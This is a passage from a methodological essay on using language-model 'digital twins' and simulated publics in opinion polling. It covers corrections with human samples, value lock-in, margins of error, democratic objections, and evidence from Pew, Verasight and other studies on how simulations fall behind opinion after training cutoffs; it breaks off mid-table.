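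This could help a researcher who has just switched models. They could have the new version answer as of an earlier month for which human results exist, extending the comparison backwards. But the awareness test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simulated person can deny knowing about a bankruptcy while its views on banks still reflect what has been written about it since. Instructions about dates also can't supply events that are missing from both the training data and the prompt.

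### Running two versions side by side

While the old and new versions of a model are both available, the researcher can give them the same personas and questions. Any difference beyond random variation is then due to the change of version. Neumann and colleagues have proposed a similar stability test.

The comparison is precise because each persona is its own control. Suppose 5,000 personas answer the same question under both versions of the model, 15% of them give different answers, and overall support falls by five percentage points. The standard error of that fall is √((0.15 − 0.05²)/5,000), or about half a point. With two separate sets of 5,000 personas, it would be about one point. Each version still has to be run several times, because even a pinned model can change some of its answers between runs.

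Running the old and new versions side by side is most useful when the inputs have changed as well as the model. For example, the old version might have put support for a policy at 46% last spring. This autumn the researcher adds recent news to the prompt, and the old version returns 43% while the new one returns 39%. Of the seven-point fall, three points come from the news and four from the change of version. Zhang and colleagues design their simulations to separate these effects by making the population, the information it receives and the model that produces the answers independently replaceable.

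The two sets of simulated answers cannot show which version is closer to public opinion. If real support is 38%, the new version is closer, and if it is 45%, the old one is.

A researcher can join the two series by removing the version effect, as statistical agencies do when they link an old price index to a new one. In this example, that means adding four points to the new version's 39%, which gives the old version's 43%. Adjusting each question this way keeps the series smooth, but it reproduces the old model's answers, including any staleness in them, and discards whatever the new model had got right about the public.

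### Correcting the result with a small human sample

The most developed answer to this problem, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, uses data from people to correct the simulated result directly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a human sample with a model's predictions.

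Take a panel whose members all have digital twins. The researcher puts a new question to the twins of N members, and nobody asks those members themselves. A separate random sample of n members answers the question in person, and so do their twins. Write yᵢ for a person's answer and ŷᵢ for the twin's, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for anything else. The estimate of real approval is

p̂ = mean of ŷ over the N twins + mean of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) over the n pairs

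The first term is an ordinary simulated share, with an expected value of q. The second compares people with their own twins, and its expected value is p − q, which is the error b with its sign reversed. The sum is therefore

q + (p − q) = p

The estimate is unbiased however wrong the twins are. If they approve too often, the second term is negative and brings the total down.

Suppose 46% of 5,000 twins approve, while the true figure is 34%. The researcher interviews 500 other members and finds that 170 of them approve, compared with 230 of their twins. The correction is (170 − 230)/500, or −12 points, so the estimate is 46 − 12 = 34%. A real sample would rarely give the true figure exactly, and the standard error describes how far off the estimate would typically be.

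That depends on how often people and their twins disagree. Because the two groups are separate, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance = q(1 − q)/N + [d − (p − q)²]/n

Here d is the share of pairs who disagree. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the difference yᵢ − ŷᵢ, and that difference is 0 when the two agree and either 1 or −1 when they don't. If 16% disagree, the variance of the estimate is 0.2484/5,000 + 0.1456/500, so its standard error is about 1.8 points. With the 500 people alone, the standard error would be √(0.34 × 0.66/500), or 2.1 points. Adding the twins therefore makes the 500 interviews as informative as roughly 660 interviews without them.

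If 25% disagree, the standard error rises to 2.3 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but averaging the 500 human answers alone would be more precise. With these figures, using the twins improves the estimate only when disagreement is below about 21%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the twins' answers a weight, λ:

p̂ = λ × (mean of ŷ over the N twins) + mean of (yᵢ − λŷᵢ) over the n pairs

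With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it is the plain average of the human answers. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the smallest variance:

λ = Cov(y, ŷ) / [Var(ŷ) × (1 + n/N)]

The covariance measures how strongly people's answers move with their twins'. Twins that reveal little about their people get a weight near zero. In practice the researcher estimates λ from the same human sample, and with a reasonably large sample the result is essentially never worse than using the people alone. In the example the best weights are about 0.60 and 0.43, and the twins help in both cases:

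| Method | Standard error, 16% disagree | Standard error, 25% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| People and twins, unweighted | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| People and twins, weighted | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

Correcting the estimate with fresh human answers keeps it centred on the real figure even when the model is out of date. If opinion moves after the training cutoff, twins and people disagree more often, so the standard error grows. A new model version may make the twins agree with people more or less often, which changes the precision of the corrected estimate but doesn't bias it. In either case, interviewing more people can make up for lost precision. Without the correction, both changes can bias the estimate, and adding more twins can't reduce that bias.

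The correction requires the model version to stay fixed within each survey, so even a researcher who welcomes new models has to keep the same version until the round ends. If the provider updates the model after the 5,000 twins have answered but before the other 500 do, the two simulated shares no longer cancel and the bias returns.

Precision remains a problem for measuring trends. If two separate rounds like the one in the example each have a standard error of 1.8 points, the change between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The change would have to exceed about five points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, or a little over four with the weighted version. Neither version could reliably detect a change as small as the three-point fall in President Trump's approval that Pew measured between January and April 2026.

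### How much the twins add in practice

The example is generous because, at 16% disagreement, the twins' answers explain nearly half of the variation in people's answers. Published gains are much smaller. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the correction to 37 opinion questions from the 2022 GSS, with census data on more than three million people in place of the 5,000 twins. The best language model improved estimates of average opinion as much as interviewing 2.8% more people would, which is 14 extra interviews in a survey of 500.

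A conventional statistical model trained on earlier GSS waves did better, at 7.5%. Both models had only demographic and economic details, and Pew's twins, with 71 further answers each, might add more. The language model's advantage is that it needs no past answers to the question, so language models are most useful for new questions. In predicting how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

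Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on a diet survey and two Pew questions, using several small models and 100 human answers per question. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86% of the true value, depending on the simulation method. The unweighted correction reduced the error but made the estimates less precise than the 100 human answers alone, equivalent to losing about a third or more of those answers. With the best weight, the average error fell to between 3 and 5%, and precision improved by up to 14% in the diet survey and less than 6% on the Pew questions.

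The drop from 86% to 5% or less came more from the human answers than from the models. On the Pew question about politics, the best weight averaged about 0.05, so the corrected estimate was close to the plain average of the 100 human answers, which can be calculated without a model.

Correcting the overall figure also doesn't guarantee a correct figure for each group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to seven groups in the diet survey, the error fell for six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To get reliable results for a group, a researcher needs enough people from that group to check its twins separately.

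Faults in the human sample also carry over into the corrected estimate. Wei and Zhu note that the method doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part or can't be reached, unless the survey's weights already do. If dissatisfied people tend to hang up, the 500 interviews overstate satisfaction and so does the corrected estimate. The people behind the twins and the people in the sample must come from the same population, with the same background details recorded in the same way.

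Human answers are therefore the scarce resource, and the researcher has to decide how to divide them. The same answer can't be used both to train the model and to correct its results, because a model trained on a person's answer will seem to predict that answer better than it predicts anyone else's. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two uses. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Larger shares for training increased precision on average, but also increased the error and made the results less predictable.

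Interviews also have to cover the right questions. Applying a correction measured on presidential approval to a question about taxes assumes that the twins are wrong by the same amount on both. Wei and Zhu suggest that survey organisations ask everyone a stable core of questions and put the rest to only part of the sample. On questions that models predict well, the correction could recover some of the precision lost by asking fewer people, which would free interview time for questions they predict badly.

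## The case for asking people instead

Some pollsters and political theorists object to having a model supply most of the answers, whether researchers freeze it or update it. They argue that surveys exist partly to find out what has changed, which a model trained on old text does badly. They also point out that simulated publics have no measure across models equivalent to the known margin of error in a survey of people. And they think consulting people has value even when their answers are predictable.

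### Finding out what has changed

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that people have inaccurate pictures of their own society, and that a democracy needs tools to correct them. An opinion article in The Straits Times, *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, uses his argument to defend real polls. Courtney Kennedy, who leads survey methods at Pew, similarly argues in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that leaders learn from polls what hardships people face and what they want the government to do differently. The political scientist James Bisbee points out in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that politicians also adjust their policies in response to polls.

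Polls can act as a check on power, especially when they contradict what a government expects or wants to hear. Staleness matters most then, because a simulated public may still show approval for a policy that has started to hurt people.

One pollster interviewed for *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) thinks simulation could work for a routine market research tracker but might miss anything novel, such as party leaders campaigning in chicken costumes. A company that sells simulated respondents told Key that it can update its model daily, faster than surveys can be done. Daily updates help only if the new data show what people now think. Economic figures can show that rents have risen, but the model still has to predict how voters feel about it.

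Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give a general reason to distrust such guesses. A model can reproduce a pattern without reproducing its causes, just as a slide rule multiplies numbers but not the way people do. They argue that researchers can usually rely on such a model only as far as they have checked its predictions against outcomes, and a new situation has no outcomes to check against yet.

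Elections eventually provide results to check simulated voters against. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, tested simulated voters on 14 competitive races. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters per state and finalized its forecasts five weeks before the vote. The table compares those forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

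| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 election results, so the simulation's Republican lean could reflect how people voted then. The errors were also largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose earlier politics are the least reliable guide to their current choice. But the polls of real people leaned the same way, by two-thirds as much. Without the average lean, the typical errors would be √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. Fourteen races are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference. Verasight considers elections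 close to a best case for simulation, though, so the gap may be wider on other subjects.

Surveys of people go out of date too. One taken in June may mislead by December, and anyone who relies on it in the meantime also assumes that nothing has changed. But readers can see how old a survey is. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members to disclose the dates of data collection. A model's training text spans many years, so its answers have no single date. Repeating a survey also picks up changes that nobody thought to look for.

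Much of this argument might no longer hold if the technology improved. If a simulated public repeatedly matched later surveys and elections, including unexpected shifts, researchers would have good reason to trust it to track changes in opinion, but they would need to keep surveying people to check whether it matched.

### Value lock-in

A model can also preserve the norms of the time when it was trained and make them harder to change, a risk known as value lock-in and described in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many people once considered unprofessional and many industries now accept. A model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text could repeat the old view. According to the same paper, researchers have done much more work on updating a model's facts than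 on updating its values.

Suppose a simulated public still disapproves of remote work after most real people have accepted it. An employer could cite the result to justify keeping everyone in the office, news reports could repeat it, and the next model could learn from those reports. A simulated result has already appeared in the news. According to Key, the news site Axios reported in March 2026 that most people trust their doctors and nurses, but did not at first say that the finding came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. A later model could learn from that article as if real people had answered.

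Updating the model may therefore not end the lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when this kind of feedback loop sustains itself. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person combines their own imperfect observations with the AI's estimate, and the AI forms its estimate from the people's. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice.

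Let λ₁ be the trust the AI places in each person and λ₂ the trust each person places in the AI, where 1 means as much as in their own judgement. The group ends up at a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

In a group of 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 in the AI are enough to lock in an error. At lower levels, the group reaches the truth. People may trust the AI less, though, as the group it draws on grows.

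The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people repeatedly consult an AI adviser on contested topics, and their opinions converged. But a language model also played these people, so the result depends on the method under dispute. In records of real conversations with OpenAI's models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it increased over time. The falls might also have occurred because a release attracted different users or uses. Neither analysis tested simulated polls directly.

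Asking people is only a partial defence against lock-in. If AI systems have already influenced what people think, a survey will record the influenced opinions. But it will also record changes that come from people's own experience, which might otherwise never reach the model.

### Known and unknown error

In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 people and reported a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Because Pew selects people at random, it can calculate how much its results would vary across samples drawn the same way. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 1.8 points of the average over all of them.

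A researcher can calculate a similar margin for repeated runs of one model, but not for the choice of model. Nobody draws models at random from a known population, so researchers can't use statistical theory to estimate how far the next model's answer is likely to be from the current one's. Smith reports that Pew's simulated results changed with the model, and Verasight notes that Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt over three months.

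An AAPOR task force went further in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), arguing that generating answers is not a way of sampling. It places surveys without human respondents largely outside "total survey error", the framework survey researchers use to account for sources of error, from missing people to misunderstood questions. AAPOR now tells members not to call AI-generated data a poll or a survey.

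The comparison flatters human surveys, though, because the margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. After counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it, the response rate for the June survey was 3%. If a share r of the people selected answer, the error from the missing people, before any weighting, is

(1 − r) × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

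If only 3% of people responded (r = 0.03) and approval differed by five points between those who responded and those who didn't, the survey would be off by 4.85 points, well over twice the stated margin. Weighting by traits such as age, education and party removes the part of the difference that those traits explain. Pollsters can't measure the rest directly, because they have no answers from the people who didn't respond.

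Weighting also requires judgement. In 2016, according to The Straits Times, Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results differed by as much as five points, more than the usual margin of error. This resembles version instability, because the people and their answers stayed the same and only the statistical model changed. Surveys that anyone can sign up for also attract bots and people who click through for the reward.

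We can therefore put a limit on one part of a human survey's error, but not on what may be the largest part of a simulated public's error. Pollsters who disagree can at least compare their survey weights to find out why, but users of two closed models can't. Better models might agree more closely but could still share a mistake. The correction method from the previous section gives a simulated result a valid margin of error, but it requires interviewing a random sample of people.

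Those interviews cost money. Pew Research Center pays respondents an average of $11 per survey, or about $38,000 for 3,488 people, before recruitment and staff costs. Sometimes there is also no time for interviews. If a council has to decide tonight whether to evacuate a town, the realistic alternative to a simulated public may be an official's guess. A simulation could be useful then if the council treats the results as a forecast. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* calls such results "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

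Rothschild and colleagues think simulated answers are probably least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach. They are more comfortable with using them to check a questionnaire for confusing wording or broken instructions before people take it.

### What consultation does besides predicting the answer

*AI can't replace polling* (Morris, 2025) retells Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer interviews one American, works out how everyone else would vote, and fills every elected office without an election. Even if the computer were always right, the winners would hold power that no voter had given them.

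Lazar and Manuali (2024) develop this objection in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They consider proposals for models that represent individual voters, and set aside whether the models predict well. In their view, democratic procedures give people an equal say and make those in power answerable to them, and taking part is good in itself. Procedures everyone can understand give the losing side a reason to accept the result, and discussion lets people change their minds and pool what they know.

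A model that votes on someone's behalf removes most of their part in the decision. The losing side can't inspect how a language model reached its answer the way it can recount votes. Lazar and Manuali also object that these systems treat preferences as fixed. They accept that letting people revise their views over several rounds would solve that problem, but it would not give people the experience of dealing directly with those who disagree with them.

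Suppose 60% of residents oppose a new homeless shelter, but 55% would support it after a series of public meetings. A perfect simulation could predict both figures. If the council relies on the second prediction and builds the shelter without holding the meetings, 60% of residents will still oppose it. They won't have heard the arguments that would have persuaded them or had a chance to improve the plan.

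In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by using a model to predict what its members would say. He calls that "technocratic ventriloquism". He accepts simulations as a way to anticipate objections or notice who a policy might affect, if the people concerned can correct the simulations and still take part in the decision.

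Comments from participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) give some support to the case for asking people. Participants judged a group decision partly by whether they could see how it was reached, and one valued having a vote that counted as much as everyone else's. Another admitted to trusting the process when a proposal passed and questioning it when one failed, so having a say evidently doesn't guarantee that losers will accept the outcome.

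The same objection applies to ordinary opinion polls. Most people are never in the sample, those who are usually answer alone, and the result binds nobody. Much of the argument therefore supports votes, public hearings and citizens' assemblies rather than polls. But unlike a simulated public, Pew's method gives nearly every US adult a chance of being asked and lets respondents who change their minds change the result.

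How much this matters depends on the decision. A drinks company doesn't need the public's authorisation to launch a new flavour of cola. Lazar and Manuali themselves care much more about equality and authorisation when the state uses force than when a company sets conversational norms for a chatbot.

Making the models more accurate or more current doesn't resolve this objection, because it applies even if the prediction is right. Kennedy takes a similar position on polling. She thinks AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says the point of a poll is to ask real people.

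## Whether simulated publics follow opinion after the training cutoff

Whether to freeze a model, update it or ask people instead depends partly on how far a simulated public falls behind real opinion after the model's training cutoff. The most detailed evidence comes from the digital twins that Pew Research Center described in September 2026. Pew compared them with three of its own surveys, all conducted after the cutoff, which included some long-standing questions.

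### Pew's three surveys

Pew Research Center took the surveys from its American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected US adults. It simulated only members who had also taken the 2025 survey used for the profiles. For the January survey, it simulated 6,700 of the 8,512 respondents to save money. Pew gave each twin the questions and answer options in the same order its human counterpart had seen them, and in Spanish if that person had answered in Spanish.

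The twins ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data end in August 2025. Pew began simulating the March and April surveys the day after the real answers came in. It had used the January survey to try out different set-ups, so those runs came later. Pew Research Center gives these dates and average errors:

| Human interviews (2026) | Twins' answers (2026) | Time since cutoff | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
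| 20–26 January | 9–12 March and 7–10 April | 5 months | 11.3 points |
| 23–29 March | 30 March–2 April | 7 months | 14.7 points |
| 20–26 April | 27 April–1 May | 8 months | 11.2 points |

The average error did not grow steadily with time since the cutoff, but the surveys covered different subjects. The March survey dealt mainly with world affairs and included factual questions, which may be harder to simulate. A better test of staleness is a question that Pew has asked repeatedly.

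### Approval of President Trump

Pew Research Center measured approval of President Trump seven times between February 2025 and April 2026 and simulated the last two surveys. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, February 2025 | 47% | 10% | 84% |
| People, April 2025 | 40% | 7% | 75% |
| People, June 2025 | 41% | 7% | 80% |
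| People, August 2025 | 38% | 6% | 74% |
| People, autumn 2025 | 40% | 6% | 78% |
| People, January 2026 | 37% | 6% | 72% |
| People, April 2026 | 34% | 5% | 69% |
| Twins, January 2026 | 46% | 7% | 88% |
| Twins, April 2026 | 46% | 8% | 88% |

The twins' 46% is close to the real figure from February 2025, soon after Trump's second term began, so the simulation looks about a year out of date. But the training data continue until August 2025, when approval was already down to 38%. A simulation that matched opinion at the cutoff would have been four points too high in April 2026. The actual error was three times as large:

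46 − 34 = (46 − 38) + (38 − 34) = 8 + 4

Only the last four points must come from changes after the cutoff. The other eight could also be a kind of lag, if the model relies mostly on text about early 2025 or before. Based on the overall figure alone, staleness could explain anywhere from four points to all 12.

Among simulated Republicans, 88% approved, a higher share than among real Republicans in any of the seven surveys. Even a model that reproduced opinion from February 2025 would have returned only 84%, so lag within this series can explain at most 15 of the 19 points by which the twins overstated Republican approval in April. The twins' overall approval was close to February's partly by coincidence, because too many simulated Republicans and too few simulated Democrats approved for that date, and these errors offset each other.

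Staleness could still be the explanation if Republicans rated Trump higher in his first term, which the series leaves out, because the model could be mixing in opinion from those years. But the twins also exaggerated party differences on subjects that have little to do with Trump. For example, 86% of Democratic twins said that billionaires are bad for the country, compared with 45% of real Democrats. If the model tends to make party members too alike, that would push up Republican approval of Trump at any date.

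The twins failed on the group whose approval had changed. They were nearly right about Democrats, but real Democratic approval had been between 5% and 7% since April 2025, so a constant answer would have stayed close whether or not the twins could follow a trend.

Pew had asked more than 120 of the simulated questions at least once before. The twins' average error on these was 12 points, the same as for all questions, regardless of how much opinion had changed since Pew first asked. If staleness were the main cause of the errors, they should be larger on questions where opinion had changed more. This is only a rough test, because some of the change happened long before August 2025 and the training data could reflect it. Sorting the questions by how much opinion had changed since the cutoff would be more informative.

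### Events after the cutoff

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, six months after the model's training data ended. In April, 36% of US adults approved of the American strikes, compared with 48% of the twins. Approval was 9% among both real and simulated Democrats, but 93% of simulated Republicans approved, compared with 67% of real ones.

So the simulation could predict how the parties would divide over a new event, but it missed the third of Republicans who disagreed with their party. It also exaggerated how many Democrats thought the war would leave the Iranian people worse off, with 94% of simulated Democrats saying so compared with 56% of real Democrats.

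On immigration enforcement, the error among Republicans went the other way. Among real Republicans, 67% said it was acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces while working, compared with 35% of simulated Republicans. Among all adults, the figures were 38% and 17%. A researcher therefore couldn't correct the twins' answers on recent events by subtracting a fixed political lean.

The date of the event also isn't enough to explain these errors. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), GPT-5.1 came within an average of five points of the January results on both face coverings and presidential approval. OpenAI released that model in November 2025, so it can't have learned the January results in training either.

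The twins did particularly badly on Pew's question about how much people had heard about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services. Of the twins, 94% chose "a little", compared with 49% of real adults. About a quarter of real adults had heard a lot and another quarter had heard nothing at all, but only 3% of the twins gave each of those answers.

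Opinion on this subject was also changing fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), the share of adults who called data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August, and the share who thought them bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%. A simulated public that matched the January figures would, with an unchanged model, have been off by 15 points on the first question and 19 on the second by August.

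Most opinions don't change that quickly, and some of the largest errors Pew found have no obvious connection with recent events. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that all the twins answered that China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real adults. And 98% of twins answered that China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, which was 56 points too high. The model appears to have given a common view to almost every twin, and newer training data might not fix that.

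In the same survey, weeks after the war with Iran began, 92% of twins said Iran's influence in the world had stayed about the same, compared with 33% of real adults. The model had no training text about the war, and it also tended to give nearly everyone the same answer. Both could have contributed to the gap, but this result alone can't show which mattered more.

### Surveys before and after the cutoff

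If missing training data were the main problem, a model should do better on surveys from before its cutoff than on later ones. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in surveys of people who monitor organisations' computer systems for attacks. The surveys came out every year from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, and covered topics such as staffing, tools and automation.

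For each year, Giarimpampa and colleagues told seven models to estimate what percentage of these workers would choose each answer. They ran every model ten times for each year and measured how far its percentages were from the published ones. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data end in 2021, which leaves several surveys on each side of the cutoff.

Agreement with the real surveys was low in every year. It was no better before the cutoffs and did not get steadily worse after them. The ten runs of each model gave very similar results, so random variation does not explain the low agreement.

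This doesn't show that simulated publics stay current. A simulation that is already wrong for other reasons has less accuracy to lose, and a large constant error can hide staleness. If errors from two sources are unrelated, their squares add up. Suppose a simulation typically misses by 12 points for reasons unrelated to time, and opinion then moves by a typical five points, up on some questions and down on others. The typical error becomes

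√(12² + 5²) = 13 points

A five-point shift in opinion matters a great deal to anyone following a trend, but it adds only one point to the error, so an average over many questions could easily hide it.

The results also may not carry over to current simulated publics. The models were old or small by 2026 standards, with two having only three billion and eight billion parameters. They estimated percentages for a whole group instead of answering as individual personas, and most of the questions were about working practices more than opinions.

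### A simulation that was ahead of its time

A Korean study produced an error that looks like the opposite of staleness. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions about technology use as roughly 8,000 fictional Koreans. They compared the answers with a national survey conducted through home interviews each summer. Gemini's training data end in January 2025, between the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

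Kim and Cho compared one set of simulated answers with the data from both years. The figures for short videos cover only people who use online video services.

| | Have used generative AI | Watch short videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real share, 2024 | 13.7% | 69.6% |
| Real share, 2025 | 31.6% | 86.5% |
| Simulation's error against 2024 | +26.2 points | −40.0 points |
| Simulation's error against 2025 | +7.3 points | −58.0 points |

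The same simulated answers were compared with real figures for 2024 and 2025, so the error changed only because the real figures did. Real use of generative AI rose by about 18 points, towards a simulated figure of nearly 40%, and the error shrank by about the same amount, while real viewing of short videos rose by about 17 points, away from a simulated figure of nearly 30%, and the error grew. A stale simulation should have given too low a figure for generative AI, which was spreading fast, but this one was far too high for 2024, a year its training data covered, and much closer for 2025.

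A fixed simulation can therefore become more accurate without following changes in opinion, if the public's answers happen to move toward the simulated ones. Across all eight kinds of technology in the study, the average error hardly changed, at 17.0 points against the 2024 survey and 17.5 against the 2025 one.

The large error on short videos seems to come partly from the wording of the question. The survey asked about a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok in a separate test, the simulated share rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. They didn't try the new wording on people, so it's unclear how much human answers would have changed. Still, a researcher who saw only the original question could easily conclude that the model had missed a trend.

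Kim and Cho also used the 2024 survey to correct the simulation and applied the same correction to 2025. The corrected estimates were no more accurate than figures from an earlier survey wave, even though old survey figures can also go out of date.

### Candidates, zoning and Venezuela

Politicians who have recently become prominent are another hard case. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models predicted directly, without personas, what share of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate.

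Compared with five polls, all nine model set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability by 10 to 40 points. The polls were split almost evenly, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put her favourability above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, usually five to ten points, and their direction depended on the poll. Versions with web access changed their answers more often but weren't consistently more accurate.

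Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had much more training text about Trump, who had been prominent in politics for a decade, than about Harris as a presidential candidate. This may explain why the models disagreed more about Harris. It doesn't explain why all nine erred in the same direction, and a figure above 80% is unlikely to come from an earlier poll. Parikh and colleagues also mention biased training text and safety training as possible causes.

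Verasight has also run several tests on recent issues. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it surveys real people, but it publishes enough detail for readers to examine its reasoning. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared 1,500 people's answers from June 2025 with those of personas built from the same people's demographic and political details. Morris puts the training cutoff of the best-performing model, GPT-4o mini, at September 2024.

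Morris asked about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, part of a set of proposals known as the Abundance Agenda, because the model should have had little or no information about it. The change was supported by 28% of people and 59% of the personas. Another 29% of people said they didn't know or weren't sure, an answer that none of the personas gave. Leaving those people out raises real support to 39%, still 20 points below support among the personas.

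The same model put approval of President Trump at 39%, only three points below the 42% found among people. Yet this question also asked about something after the cutoff, since Trump's second term began in January 2025. The questions differed in how well party predicts the answer. A persona's party is a good guide to approval of the president, but a poor one to opinion on an unfamiliar zoning proposal. The three-point error also makes the models look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Morris tried several and reported the most accurate one. The models' average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points.

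Verasight found a similar pattern in June 2026 with a more elaborate method and GPT-5.4. These are the average errors for six of its 16 questions:

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 points |
| Budget choices between taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 points |
| Whether Washington, DC should become a state | 8.8 points |
| Whether military action in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 points |
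| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |

The strike on Venezuela took place in January 2026, after the model's training, and the war with Iran began later. But the simulation's error on Iran was about half its error on statehood for Washington, DC, which has been debated for decades. As with Pew's question about data centres, the simulation had trouble estimating how much people had heard. Attention to the news depends on what the media cover and who follows it, and party predicts both poorly.

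Verasight compared the simulated answers on presidential approval with the combined results of surveys taken between May 2025 and March 2026. A simulation could match that average well and still miss a fall in approval during those months, so the low error is not evidence that the simulation can follow changes.

Verasight also tried adding current news to the prompts, but this made the results worse on most questions. A summary of the news and of national opinion acted like instructions about how to answer, so the personas' answers became too similar. Zhang and colleagues had more success with consumer confidence, where they gave different households different information. Current information may help only if simulated people receive it as unevenly as real people receive news.

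### Four ways to fall out of step

These results fit at least four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same question.

The simplest problem is that the model has no text about events after its training cutoff, so it has to guess from older patterns, such as party loyalty. Its guess may be good if people react as they have before, as Democrats did to the strikes on Iran, but it will be poor if they break with the pattern, as a third of Republicans did.

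The model may also blend opinion from the different years its training text covers, so that a simulated answer resembles an average over them:

q = Σ vₛ · p(s)

Here p(s) is the real share in year s, and vₛ is the influence of text about that year, with the influences adding up to one. If support for a policy rises by two points a year and the text is on average five years old, the simulated figure will be ten points too low even on the day of the cutoff. This lag would affect old questions as well as new ones. An average can't be higher than the highest figure in it, so the twins' 88% approval among Republicans can't be a blend of Pew's readings from 2025.

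A third possibility is that the model extrapolates trends. If its training text shows a technology spreading, the simulated answers may reflect where the trend seems to be heading. This would explain why Gemini overestimated the use of generative AI in 2024. Kim and Cho note that their results can't separate extrapolation from other causes, such as the fictional personas, whose life stories another model wrote in early 2026. Extrapolation can make a simulation look current until a trend slows or reverses.

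Finally, the persona data may be old. If someone voted for Trump in 2024 but no longer approved of him by April 2026, their profile in Pew's test would still have suggested approval.

### How to tell the causes apart

The basic test compares a model's error on the same questions before and after its training cutoff. Pew's approval series allows a small version of this. The twins' 46% would have been eight points too high in August 2025, nine in January 2026 and 12 in April. For Republicans, the errors would have been 14, 16 and 19 points. This suggests that the twins already had a large constant error and staleness added to it, but one question about one president can't establish a general rule.

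The same comparison would be possible for many more questions. Pew has earlier human results for over 120 of them, and the most useful would be those it last asked shortly before August 2025. A researcher would have to choose the questions without looking at the errors, because opinion will move towards the simulated figure on some and away from it on others. If the model reflects opinion at its cutoff, the average error should rise afterwards, most of all on questions where opinion has moved furthest.

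To find out why the error rises, the researcher could tell the model to answer as of the date of each survey. The simulated figure can then change over time even though the model stays the same. Let Δp be the real change between two surveys and Δq the simulated change. Across many questions, the slope

β = Cov(Δq, Δp) / Var(Δp)

measures how closely the simulation follows opinion. A slope of 1 means that a real change of ten points goes with a simulated change of ten points on average, and a slope of 0 means that the simulated changes are unrelated to the real ones. Each explanation predicts a different result:

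| Explanation | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
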